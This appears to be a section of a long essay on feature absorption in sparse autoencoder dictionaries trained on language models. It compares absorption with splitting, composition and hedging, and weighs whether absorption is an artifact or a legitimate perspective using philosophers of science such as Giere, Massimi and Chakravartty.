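The researchers also measured absorption without a probe direction, using labels to count the tokens on which a latent for some of a letter's words fired and no main latent did. Across the TopK dictionaries, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based rate, so the probe is less essential than it seems.

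They then examined why the general latent does not fire. In the two-feature proof, its encoder row subtracts the specific feature until the result is zero. In a TopK dictionary, a latent can have a positive value and still not fire because other latents have larger ones. With 20 latents allowed, the general latent's value was positive on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only the more specific latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. So the general latent's encoder usually still responds to the letter, but other latents outrank it. They usually do so by a wide margin. In dictionaries allowing 80 or more active latents, the general latent's typical rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900.

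The encoder rows of the general and specific latents were also nearly perpendicular, whereas the proof gives them a cosine of about −0.71 at complete absorption. The two results may be compatible. If the specific feature is much stronger than the general one, as the large activation of latent 1085 suggests, the encoder can cancel the general feature by subtracting a small amount of the specific feature's direction.

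The effect of L0 is less general than that of width. In BatchTopK dictionaries that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 Small, average first-letter absorption rose with L0 instead of falling, from 9 percent at an L0 of 60 to 25 percent at 120 and 32 percent at 240. This may be due to the model as much as the dictionaries. As Gupte and colleagues point out, the SAEBench software warns that the first-letter test is reliable only for models with at least two billion parameters, because smaller ones don't represent enough first letters well. GPT-2 Small is far below that size, and so are the two small models that Chanin and colleagues used as a check.

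Mistral-7B is large enough, but it doesn't fit the Gemma pattern either. Dalili and Mahdavi measured 66 percent average absorption in a public Mistral dictionary with an L0 of 285. The Gemma results would predict very little absorption at that L0.

### Newer models and pruned ones

Most of these results concern models released in 2024 or earlier. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran SAEBench on dictionaries for three models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 2025. They compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens to find out how much training data a dictionary needs.

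On Gemma-2-2B, training on more data did not reliably reduce absorption, and dictionaries trained on less data often scored better. One possible reason is that a barely trained dictionary has not yet formed the word-specific latents that cause absorption. In one comparison, only 2 percent of the latents in a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens closely matched latents in the one trained on 500 million. Whatever the reason, further training seems unlikely to remove the absorption in heavily trained dictionaries.

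*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and reports that absorption responds more strongly to added capacity in the Qwen dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a public collection of dictionaries for seven newer models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with widths from 32,000 to 128,000 and an L0 of 50 or 100. These settings lie between those of the sparse Gemma dictionaries that absorb heavily and the denser ones that absorb almost nothing, so the Gemma results don't predict how the newer dictionaries would score. There seem to be no published absorption figures for models released in 2026.

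Gupte and colleagues asked what happens when the network changes and the dictionary does not. They pruned several models, which means setting some of the weights to zero to make a model cheaper to run, and then applied dictionaries trained on the original versions. Removing half the weights with three different methods barely affected absorption in the Gemma models:

| Model | Absorption score, original | Absorption score, half the weights removed |
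|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.084 | 0.079 to 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.100 | 0.091 to 0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.429 | 0.385 to 0.451 |

Other scores fell much more. One SAEBench test measures whether ablating the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected, and its score on Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.045 to between 0.013 and 0.033. The stable absorption score would make sense if absorption comes from the dictionary's encoder and decoder weights, which pruning the network doesn't change. The experiment doesn't test whether a new dictionary trained on a pruned network would absorb the same words.

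### Beyond spelling

There is little evidence on absorption outside spelling. Karvonen et al. illustrate absorption with pigs and mammals, and with India and Asia, but measure it only on first letters. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary design built around hierarchies, uses the same test, as do Gupte et al. and Ghosh et al.

First letters could easily be a special case. Spelling gives a hierarchy with no exceptions, which is the condition under which absorption adds the least reconstruction error. Each letter also covers very many words, any of which could acquire its own latent. A concept with a dozen members and unclear boundaries might behave differently.

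Dalili and Mahdavi provide the main test of this. They chose ten families of concepts (weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colors, directions, seasons, languages and animals), each with 4 to 16 members. They collected occurrences of these words in ordinary text, recorded GPT-2 Small's activations at layer 7, and trained a linear probe to tell members of a family from other tokens. They then applied the same kind of measure as for letters, with a family such as "weekday" as the general feature. They report *mean absorption*, the average share of the general direction that comes from latents other than the main ones, and *full absorption*, how often the main latents are inactive while another latent supplies a substantial part of that direction.

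For dictionaries with about 24,600 latents and an L0 of 120, the results were:

| Design | Mean absorption, letters | Mean absorption, families | Full absorption, letters | Full absorption, families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 22% | 53% | 23% | 25% |
| BatchTopK | 25% | 55% | 21% | 30% |

Absorption in these dictionaries is at least as common for families as for letters, so it is not specific to spelling. Nearly all of the difference between families and letters is in the mean, which suggests that the main latents for a family more often fire too weakly than fail to fire. Most of this would not have shown up in the older absorption rate.

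The figures are rough. The mean for TopK families had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three runs, and all the figures come from one layer of one small, old model. Treating "weekday" as a single direction is also a problem. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that features such as days and months take up several dimensions, and they show month names arranged in a ring in Mistral-7B's activations. If several latents each cover one stretch of such a ring, some may write along the probe direction without entering the main set, and the test would then record absorption even though no general "weekday" latent ever existed. The family test also involves no ablation, so it lacks the causal support that Chanin and colleagues had for "short".

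## Absorption compared with splitting, composition and hedging

Absorption is one of several ways training can produce latents that don't match features one to one. Training can also split a latent into finer ones (splitting), combine independent features in a single latent (composition), or tilt a latent toward a feature that has no latent of its own (hedging). Researchers often excuse splitting as a change in the level of detail, but treat hedging as an error. Whether absorption could count as a legitimate perspective therefore depends partly on which of these it most resembles.

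The two features from the toy experiments, "starts with S" (active on 25 percent of inputs) and "short" (active on 5 percent), can illustrate all four effects. The simplest form of splitting involves only the general feature, "starts with S". Two latents divide the S-words between them, for example into lowercase and uppercase, and both write the "starts with S" direction.

### Composition

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" latent. If the color and shape directions are perpendicular and the decoder columns have length one, using one latent instead of two lowers the L1 penalty by as much as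 complete absorption does on "short".

Composition doesn't need a hierarchy, since any color can occur with any shape, but it needs extra latents. Ten colors and ten shapes take 100 latents if each combination has its own, compared with 20 if colors and shapes are represented separately. Absorption takes no extra latents. In the four-feature experiment, four latents covered four features with or without absorption, so absorption can appear in a dictionary that is too narrow for composition.

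Composition leaves no "blue" latent. Instead, three latents share the blue inputs, and each fires on everything its label describes. Absorption keeps the general latent, but that latent fails to fire on some of the inputs its label describes. A composed latent is also easier to recognize, because "blue square" fires on fewer inputs than "blue" or "square" would. The absorbing latent for "short" can't be recognized this way from its firing pattern, because "short" always starts with S.

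Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* to take composed latents apart. A meta-SAE is a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the decoder columns of another sparse autoencoder, in this case the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 dictionary. Theirs had 2,304 latents and used about four per column. It broke the column of an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a "rugby" latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

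Absorption would produce the spelling parts, since an "Einstein" latent that has absorbed "starts with E" would have that direction in its decoder column. But absorption also requires the dictionary's "starts with E" latent not to fire on "Einstein", and a meta-SAE doesn't use information about when latents fire. It could at most supply candidates to check.

The decompositions are also approximate, since the meta-SAE explained only about 55 percent of the variance in the columns. Leask and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to pick a latent's description from five options, given descriptions of the latent's parts. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough. A meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, so it may itself compose or absorb features.

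Comparing the meta-SAE with ordinary dictionaries gives better evidence. Its latents resembled those of a dictionary of similar width trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each of the meta-SAE's decoder columns with the closest column from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This suggests that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of directions that narrower dictionaries have separate latents for.

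### Hedging

A dictionary that is too narrow has a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when two features are correlated and only one of them has a latent, that latent mixes in part of the other feature instead of tracking only its own. They call this *hedging*.

Their simplest experiment used a sparse autoencoder with a single latent. The data had two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurred on 25 percent of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 came with it:

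| Relation | Feature 2 occurs when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 occurs when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | feature 1 |
| Hierarchy | 20% | never | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | the same mixture at a low L1 penalty, feature 1 alone at a high one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

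The hierarchy has the same frequencies as "starts with S" and "short". In that run, the latent's cosine similarity with feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity with feature 1, in both the encoder and the decoder.

The reconstruction error alone can explain that figure. Suppose the latent's column points at an angle $\theta$ from $g$ toward $s$, and the latent always fires at the best possible strength. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on the input $g$ and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on the input $g + s$. Leaving out the offsets, the average error is

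$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A pure "starts with S" latent has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, about 0.038, at roughly 13 degrees, where the latent's cosine with $s$ is 0.24 times its cosine with $g$. The error is lower there because the latent reconstructs both features imperfectly instead of reconstructing only one perfectly.

A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't correct the latent's tilt toward "short", because "short" never occurs without "starts with S" and so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs. When two features are merely positively correlated, the tilt makes the latent fire on some inputs that contain only feature 2, and a heavy enough penalty then removes the tilt.

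Hedging, with its 13-degree tilt, makes the latent activate more strongly on "short" (about 1.20) than on other S-words (about 0.97), whereas complete absorption stops it from activating on "short" at all.

As a control, Chanin and colleagues gave the sparse autoencoder a second latent. The autoencoder then recovered both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated data, even at the low penalty. For hierarchical features, a second latent leads to absorption instead, so the same hierarchical data can produce hedging with one latent and absorption with two.

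Hedging has been attributed to the reconstruction error and absorption to the sparsity penalty. Tang and colleagues prove that an absorbed pattern can arise under a pure reconstruction loss, which weakens this distinction, but two other differences don't depend on it. Hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption in wider ones, so narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption tends to increase hedging. Hedging also changes a latent's encoder row and decoder column in the same way, whereas absorption changes the general latent's encoder row and the specific latent's decoder column.

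Chanin and colleagues used this last contrast to look for hedging in language models. They added 64 latents to each of several trained dictionaries, then trained both these expanded versions and unexpanded copies on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should lose that part. Absorption by a new specific latent should leave the old decoder columns unchanged. They measured how much more the old columns differed between the expanded and unexpanded versions along the new latents' directions than along random directions.

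On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest tested. In one case, a single added latent came to fire on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. This looks like the general and specific pair expected from the toy experiment.

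The four effects can now be compared by what each does to a "starts with S" latent:

| Effect | Features involved | What happens to the latent | In wider dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | one feature | several latents share the S-words, and each writes "starts with S" | more |
| Composition | independent features | latents for pairs, such as "plural S-word", replace it | more |
| Hedging | correlated features, one without a latent | it mixes in part of "short" and fires more strongly there | less |
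| Absorption | a general and a specific feature, each with a latent | it stays silent on "short", and the "short" latent writes both directions | more |

Papers use these terms differently. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for the reverse case, in which a general latent such as "fruit" replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. An L0 penalty favors this when several of the specific features occur together and differ little, because activating one latent instead of several reduces the penalty and loses little detail. They point out that *A is for Absorption* uses the word differently. They also describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, although the two matched in the hedging experiments.

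### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep both latents

Absorption is much harder to separate from splitting than from hedging. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) claims that absorption is simply a form of splitting. The claim rests on the condition that, at an optimum under an L1 penalty, no latent fires only while another is active. This condition rules out separate latents for "starts with S" and "short".

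The two-feature proof showed that, for perpendicular directions, moving a little of the general direction into the specific latent's column keeps the reconstruction intact and lowers the penalty. The same move works at other angles. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two columns, and let $\varepsilon$ be the small amount moved for each unit of the "short" latent's activation. The general latent's share of the penalty falls by $\varepsilon$, while the specific latent's share rises by only about $c\,\varepsilon$ because its column is longer. The total penalty therefore falls by about $(1-c)\,\varepsilon$, which is positive unless $c = 1$ and the two latents write the same direction.

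If "short" sometimes occurred without an S, this move would run into trouble. On such an input the general latent is already at zero and can't go lower. The change would then require raising the general latent on every input and subtracting the excess through the decoder offset, which adds to the penalty. Weighing that cost against the saving gives Dorrell's condition for a pair of latents:

$$1 - c \;\le\; \frac{M}{m}$$

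Here $m$ is the specific latent's average activation over all inputs, and $M$ is its highest activation on inputs where the general latent is inactive. In a strict hierarchy $M$ is zero, so the pair fails unless $c = 1$. The absorbed pair passes easily. Its columns have a cosine of 0.71, so the left side is 0.29. The absorbing latent fires at 1.41 on 5 percent of inputs, always when the general latent is inactive, so the right side is 20.

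Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 24,576 latents. About 3,700 of them fired on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, and none of the 14 million pairs among these broke the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent brought in 8,800 latents and still produced no violations. The test can fail, since 146 pairs broke the condition when Dorrell applied the dictionary to layer 4 instead of layer 8, where it was trained. On French and German text, a latent that normally fires on foreign words in English fired so widely that latents for common grammatical patterns fired only alongside it.

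This is weaker evidence about absorption than it appears. A pair can pass if the specific latent fires without the general one on just one token. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet it and still be partly absorbed. The test also covered only frequent latents. A latent for one ordinary word such as "short" would seldom fire on 0.2 percent of tokens, so the test probably left out most of the latents that absorb first letters. Like the proof that Plascencia cites, the theory assumes the best possible activations for every input.

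### The same dictionary under two names

Dorrell uses the example of "dog" and "labrador". An optimal dictionary can't have both a latent that fires on every dog and one that fires on every labrador. It can drop the "dog" latent and give every breed its own, which is splitting, or keep a "dog" latent that fires only on dogs not covered by a more specific latent, which is absorption. Both turn overlapping categories into mutually exclusive ones, so Dorrell treats the remaining dogs as one more category in a split.

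The two-feature example bears this out. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for all S-words, and widening it adds a second. Let the two latents divide the S-words into "short" and the rest, and let each write whatever its own inputs have in common:

| | Fires on | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | S-words other than "short" | $g$ |
| Latent 2 | "short" | $g + s$ |

Complete absorption, where $\delta = 1$, produces this same dictionary. Someone who expected a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent would call it absorption, while someone who watched one latent become two would call it a split. Both descriptions fit the same dictionary, so no measurement on it could decide between them.

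The equivalence also explains why absorption grows with width. Suppose "small" makes up 4 percent of inputs and "seven" 3 percent. Once "short" has its own latent, the general latent fires on 20 percent of inputs. Adding a latent for "small" reduces this to 16 percent, and one for "seven" to 13 percent. If every S-word gets a latent, the general latent never fires and the split is complete. On this account, an absorbed dictionary is partway through a split, which agrees with the higher absorption in wider Gemma dictionaries. In Dorrell's limiting case, an unlimited dictionary could give every input its own latent.

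### One direction or two

The equivalence depends on counting any division of a latent's inputs as a split. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines splitting more narrowly. In its model, the latents produced by a split all have the same decoder column as the original and only divide its inputs. In absorption, the general latent keeps its column but loses some inputs, and the absorbing latent's column combines the general and specific directions.

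The two models differ in what they save. In the splitting model, one latent fires on each input before and after, at the same strength and along the same direction, so the sparsity penalty doesn't change. Dividing S-words by case, for example, would gain nothing unless the two groups also differed in direction, in which case separate columns could improve the reconstruction. Absorption does lower the penalty. If the general feature is $r$ times as strong as the specific one where both occur, each unit of the specific feature saves

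$$1 + r - \sqrt{1+r^2}.$$

With equal strengths, the reduction is 59 percent of the penalty the general latent would have added on those inputs. For latent 1085, whose decoder column has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, $r$ is about 0.12 if the probe points along the general feature. Absorption then removes about 94 percent of the general latent's penalty. The absorbing latent's column would still have a cosine of about 0.99 with a pure "short" direction, so anyone comparing decoder columns would probably take it for an ordinary "short" latent.

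Suvorikova and colleagues describe the difference with *optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. They give each latent an amount of mass equal to its average squared activation. Moving mass between two latents is cheap if they tend to fire together. For the toy frequencies, the cheapest plan from the unabsorbed dictionary to the absorbed one is:

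| | To the remainder latent | To the absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| From the "starts with S" latent (0.25) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| From the "short" latent (0.05) | 0 | 0.05 |

In a split, one latent's mass goes to several others, which receive mass only from that latent. Here, the "starts with S" latent loses a fifth of its mass to the absorbing latent, which also receives all the mass of the "short" latent. Absorption therefore combines a split of the general latent with a merger of two features.

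This reading depends on how one measures similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the general and specific features push the network's output in opposite directions. If the transport cost depends on these effects rather than on co-firing, the optimal plan sends as much of the specific latent's mass as possible to the remainder latent, even though those two latents never fire on the same input. Their plan also covers only the four latents, whereas in a full dictionary others would compete for the same mass.

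Granting Dorrell's argument, the remaining difference between absorption and a pure split is that absorption merges two features into one latent. After a pure split, every S-word still activates a latent that writes only "starts with S", so a person can remove that feature from any S-word without changing its other features. After absorption, "short" has no such latent. One activation sets the amount of both "short" and "starts with S", and setting it to zero removes both. Relabeling the general latent as "S-words other than short" would make its label accurate but wouldn't restore separate control of the two features. Many real splits may have the same problem, because each new latent also merges features if it adds a direction of its own, as in Dorrell's version of "dog" and its breeds.

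Calling this a merger assumes that the network had two features, but the activations can't establish that in the strict toy case, where they take only the values zero, $g$ and $g + s$. A network with two mutually exclusive features, "short" along the diagonal and "other S-word" along $g$, would produce the same activations, and the absorbed dictionary would have recovered its features perfectly. Neither Dorrell nor Suvorikova and colleagues discuss this possibility. Ruling it out requires other evidence, such as the strengths of the two features varying separately, or later layers using the letter direction on "short" in its own right. The ablation that left the letter direction of latent 1085 intact provides some evidence that later layers do this.

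## What perspectival realism counts as a perspective and what as an error

If the network does represent "starts with S" on the word "short", an absorbed dictionary could be wrong or only different from an unabsorbed one. Which it is depends on what people can fairly demand of a description made from a particular perspective. Perspectival realists have studied this question for science in general, using examples such as eyes, brain scanners, fluids and electrons.

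### Color vision and instruments

The philosopher Ronald Giere opened the current debate with *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), which starts from color. As Ruyant explains in *Perspectival realism and norms of scientific representation*, people treat colors as properties that objects keep even in the dark, yet colors also depend on human senses. Someone with red-green color blindness sorts a set of paint chips into fewer groups than someone with typical vision. Both groupings track real differences in how the chips reflect light, and neither is a mistake.

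Giere extended this to instruments and then to models, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains. Scientists now observe mostly through instruments, and each instrument responds to a limited range of inputs, as the eye does. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the structure of a brain, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show which parts are active. Scientists who build a model likewise select some features of their target and ignore others, so the model reflects both the world and their way of looking at it.

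Few people would dispute this much, but Giere also claimed that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". On this view, a model succeeds by being similar to its target in the respects that matter for its users' purposes, not by being true.

Taken literally, Giere's view is too lenient for a case like absorption. If "starts with S" is absent on "short" according to a dictionary, and that counts as true relative to the dictionary, then no dictionary can be wrong about the network, and nobody could call anything in it an artifact. Giere could answer that similarity is still a constraint, because a latent that misses "short" is a poor match for the network if the user wants to know about spelling. But then whether the latent is in error depends on what users want, and a user with no interest in spelling would have no grounds to object.

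### Truth and justification

Michela Massimi's version offers a firmer basis for this distinction. In *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, Massimi (2012) argues that facts about nature make a belief true or false regardless of perspective, but whether a person is justified in holding it depends on perspective.

The main example is J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays in 1897. Thomson measured the ratio of mass to charge and concluded that the rays consist of negatively charged particles, but he called them "corpuscles" and refused to call them electrons. This was reasonable at the time, because "electron" then meant a structural feature of the ether, an immaterial medium that physicists believed filled space, and Thomson's particles were material. Later physicists gave up the ether. They kept the negatively charged particles and the measured ratio, but dropped the claim that the particles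 were not electrons. Claims made from one perspective can therefore be assessed from another, which may support some and reject others.

Massimi's book *Perspectival Realism* (2022) defines a perspective as the actual practice of a scientific community at a given time. This practice includes the community's knowledge claims, the experimental, theoretical and technological resources for making them, and the principles that justify relying on those resources. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* stresses that truth remains a matter of correspondence with the world.

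By Massimi's definition, a dictionary is only one part of a perspective. The other parts include probes, ablation, and the rules by which researchers turn firings into claims, such as labeling a latent by the inputs on which it fires most strongly, or inferring that a feature is absent when its latent is silent. A critic can therefore reject the rule about silent latents without objecting to the dictionary itself. Treating each dictionary width as a perspective fits Giere's usage better, since for Giere a single instrument or model can offer one.

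### Judging one perspective from another

In "Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth" (2018), Massimi describes how such judgments work. Each perspective has two roles. As a *context of use*, it sets the standards that its own claims have to meet. As a *context of assessment*, it lets people check whether claims from elsewhere go on meeting the standards they were supposed to meet. Course slides from the University of Pittsburgh (2020) list accuracy, empirical testability, projectability and heuristic fruitfulness among these standards. (A claim is projectable if it extends to new cases.)

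The slides illustrate this with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Hydrodynamics treats a fluid as a continuous substance and viscosity as one of its properties. Statistical mechanics treats the fluid as many molecules and explains viscosity by the momentum they carry from faster layers into slower ones. A physicist who works with molecules can still confirm the hydrodynamic claim that honey is more viscous than water.

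*Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation*, which applies Massimi's account to neuroscience, explains that a claim can meet the standards of its own perspective and still turn out false in another, so meeting those standards is not enough. Both perspectives must also share the standards, or each could approve its own claims. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton and a modern particle physicist both value precision, though a measurement that was precise for Newton may not be precise enough now.

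Dictionaries fit this scheme fairly well. A linear probe trained on labeled words can serve as a context of assessment for latent 6510. The claim that the latent fires almost only on S-words holds up, but the claim that "starts with S" is absent whenever the latent doesn't fire fails on "short". However, the probe is not a neutral standard, and it took an ablation to make the result convincing.

### Chakravartty's objection

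In *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* (2010), Anjan Chakravartty, a defender of scientific realism, rejects two claims that would make perspectivism controversial. The first is that people can know only perspectival facts. The second is that no other facts exist.

The selectivity of instruments proves neither claim. A detector that responds only to charge can still establish that charged bodies exert forces on each other. Conflicting models look like a harder problem. Physicists model water as a continuous medium to explain waves and as separate particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it, and water can't be both. Chakravartty answers that the models describe *dispositions*, meaning how a thing behaves under given conditions. For example, salt dissolves in fresh water but not in saturated water, and both statements are true from every perspective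 once the conditions are specified.

We can restate absorption in the same way. "Latent 6510 does not fire on 'short' in a layer-3 dictionary of width 16,000 and L0 59" is a fact about what the network and the training method produce together, and it is true whichever dictionary width someone prefers.

The restatement is safe, but it doesn't settle much here, because any artifact can be stated as a true fact if the description includes the conditions that produced it. If a smudge on a lens makes every star look blurred, it is true that stars look blurred through that lens. People want to know whether they may drop the conditions and conclude something about the star, or about the network. Chakravartty was arguing against relativism about truth and didn't set out to answer that.

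Massimi's reply raises a related problem. Knowing that electrons have charge requires trusting the instruments that detect it, and the dispositional account doesn't explain what justifies that trust. Massimi answers that a belief based on an instrument's reading has to fit with other beliefs, for instance about how somebody wired and calibrated the device. Otherwise the justification could be circular. An experimenter could read a charge off an electrometer, come to believe that the particles have that charge, and decide that the electrometer was right because its reading matches the belief. After many repetitions the experimenter would conclude that the electrometer is reliable, although all the evidence came from the electrometer.

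Someone would be reasoning in the same circle if they concluded that the feature is absent on "short" because latent 6510 doesn't fire there, and then called the latent accurate because it didn't fire. Chakravartty and Massimi disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Massimi grants that non-perspectival facts make beliefs true. Both would accept that there is a fact about whether the network represents "starts with S" on "short".

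The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hasok Chang's view that what exists depends on the conceptual framework, so claims about it are true or false only within one. It also reports Margaret Morrison's objection to perspectivism. Physicists have more than two dozen models of the atomic nucleus, most of them incompatible. One treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid and predicts well, although physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object. Morrison concludes that perspectivism about such models is only instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for prediction. Her objection also applies to sparse autoencoder dictionaries, because good reconstruction can't show that their latents match the network's features.

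### Omissions, idealizations and artifacts

A description can fall short of the full truth without containing an error. Chakravartty separates *abstraction*, which represents only some features of a thing, from *idealization*, which represents features as they could not really be. A street map that omits trees is an abstraction, while treating water as continuous is an idealization that physicists use knowing that water consists of molecules.

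Artifacts are different because the people who report them believe them. The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen found no standard definition of an artifact in the philosophy of science, so they wrote their own account, "Experimental Artefacts". According to *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from their university, WashU, the account has a causal part and a pragmatic part. The causal part is that an experiment relies on a chain of causes from the thing studied to the data, and an artifact arises when some other process disrupts that chain. The pragmatic part is that the right chain depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones make bright sparkles on a sonogram. The sparkles are an artifact for an anatomist, because nothing in the kidney looks like them, but a doctor can infer from them that something in the kidney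 is scattering the sound.

The same holds for the gap in latent 6510, which misleads someone who wants a list of S-words but is a clue for someone looking for hierarchies among features. What counts as an artifact depends on the researcher's question, but once the question is settled, it is a matter of fact whether the data can be used to answer it.

Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, locates the error in the inference instead. Scientists use background assumptions to infer a result from data, and an artifact occurs when one of those assumptions is false. In a well-known psychology experiment, people held a pen in their teeth, which was supposed to work the muscles used in smiling, and then rated how funny some cartoons were. Feest argues that such artificial conditions are not a defect in themselves. The result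 would be an artifact if the pen didn't work those muscles, or if the ratings didn't measure amusement.

By this standard, nobody can dismiss a sparse autoencoder merely because its sparsity penalty is artificial. The assumption to check is that a feature is absent whenever its latent is inactive. In the toy experiments, this assumption held for independent features but failed for the general feature in a hierarchy, and the dictionary doesn't show which latents it fails for.

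Most of a dictionary's shortcomings are easy to sort along these lines. A GPT-2 dictionary of width 768 with no latent for "make sure" omits something. Giving each feature a single fixed direction is an idealization, and probably a poor one for months if they lie on a ring. Absorption is harder to classify because a researcher who knows about it could treat it as another idealization and allow for it.

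Map projections show what it would take to allow for a distortion. Chakravartty uses the Mercator projection, which roughly preserves the shapes of land masses but distorts their relative sizes. At 60 degrees of latitude it doubles lengths and so quadruples areas. Anyone who knows the latitude can undo this, so the map misleads only people who don't know the rule. Absorption has no comparable rule, because which words starting with S the latent misses depends on the training run. Finding them requires a probe, and the probe already supplies the information the latent was supposed to give. Until someone finds them, the gap acts as an artifact for anyone who takes the latent's label at face value.

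### The mesosome

Biologists have had to decide such a case. From the 1950s on, electron microscopes showed pockets of folded membrane inside many bacteria. Biologists named them *mesosomes* and proposed that they helped with cell division, among other functions. Technicians had first fixed the cells with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide, dried them, embedded them in plastic and cut them into thin slices. In the 1970s, researchers began to freeze cells very quickly instead. The mesosomes were then small, rare or missing, but they appeared when researchers added the chemical fixative before freezing. By the 1980s, most microbiologists had concluded that the preparation created them.

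Philosophers disagree about what justified this conclusion. One natural candidate is agreement between methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that if two very different kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots, it would be an absurd coincidence for the pattern not to be real. The article adds that this argument doesn't help when only one kind of apparatus can do the job, as with the electron microscope. Scientists then need other checks, such as calibration.

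In "Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes" (1993), Nicolas Rasmussen argued that agreement between methods did not settle whether mesosomes were real. Several methods had seemed to support mesosomes while biologists believed in them, and he thought the general principles that philosophers favor were too vague to resolve laboratory disputes. Sylvia Culp replied in "Defending Robustness" (1994) that agreement between methods did favor the right side, because the evidence against mesosomes came from a wider range of techniques that depended on different assumptions. In "Mesosomes: A Study in the Nature of Experimental Reasoning" (1999), Robert Hudson argued that both had missed how the biologists reasoned. The biologists had asked whether each way of preparing cells was reliable, and they had independent reasons to think that chemical fixation damages membranes.

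On Culp's account, someone investigating absorption would train many kinds of dictionary and check which results persist, taking care that the methods don't share a flaw. On Hudson's, one well-understood cause may be enough. The two-feature proof is evidence of Hudson's kind, since it traces the gap to the sparsity penalty.

The parallel between mesosomes and absorption is imperfect. The fixative created a structure that living cells don't have, but strict absorption adds no false feature. Instead, latent 6510 is inactive on some inputs where its feature is present. This error is less dramatic than a nonexistent structure and harder to notice.

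Understanding the instrument may not be strictly required either. In *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry*, Thebault and Okasha (2026) question the usual assumption that observations count as evidence for a phenomenon only if scientists have calibrated their apparatus and know how it works. Their leading example is Galileo's telescope, which people used well before they understood it. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders are in a somewhat better position, because they can build artificial data with known features and check which ones the autoencoder recovers.

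### Are features real?

Philosophers of interpretability have mostly argued about the prior question of whether a network has one correct set of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network contains explanations of its own behavior, which researchers can extract. They describe features as unseen entities that researchers have to posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's.

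Absorption is a hard case for that definition because the absorbed and unabsorbed dictionaries in the two-feature proof would be equally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the steps of an explanation to match the mechanisms inside the network. That requirement might distinguish the two dictionaries, but only with evidence about what later layers do.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take nearly the opposite view. They criticize the search for the "One True Decomposition" and point out that researchers often treat feature splitting as a problem only because they assume such a decomposition exists. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard allows for dictionaries of different widths, but it doesn't automatically excuse absorption. An absorbed dictionary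 is a worse tool for intervention because it gives no separate control of "starts with S" on "short".

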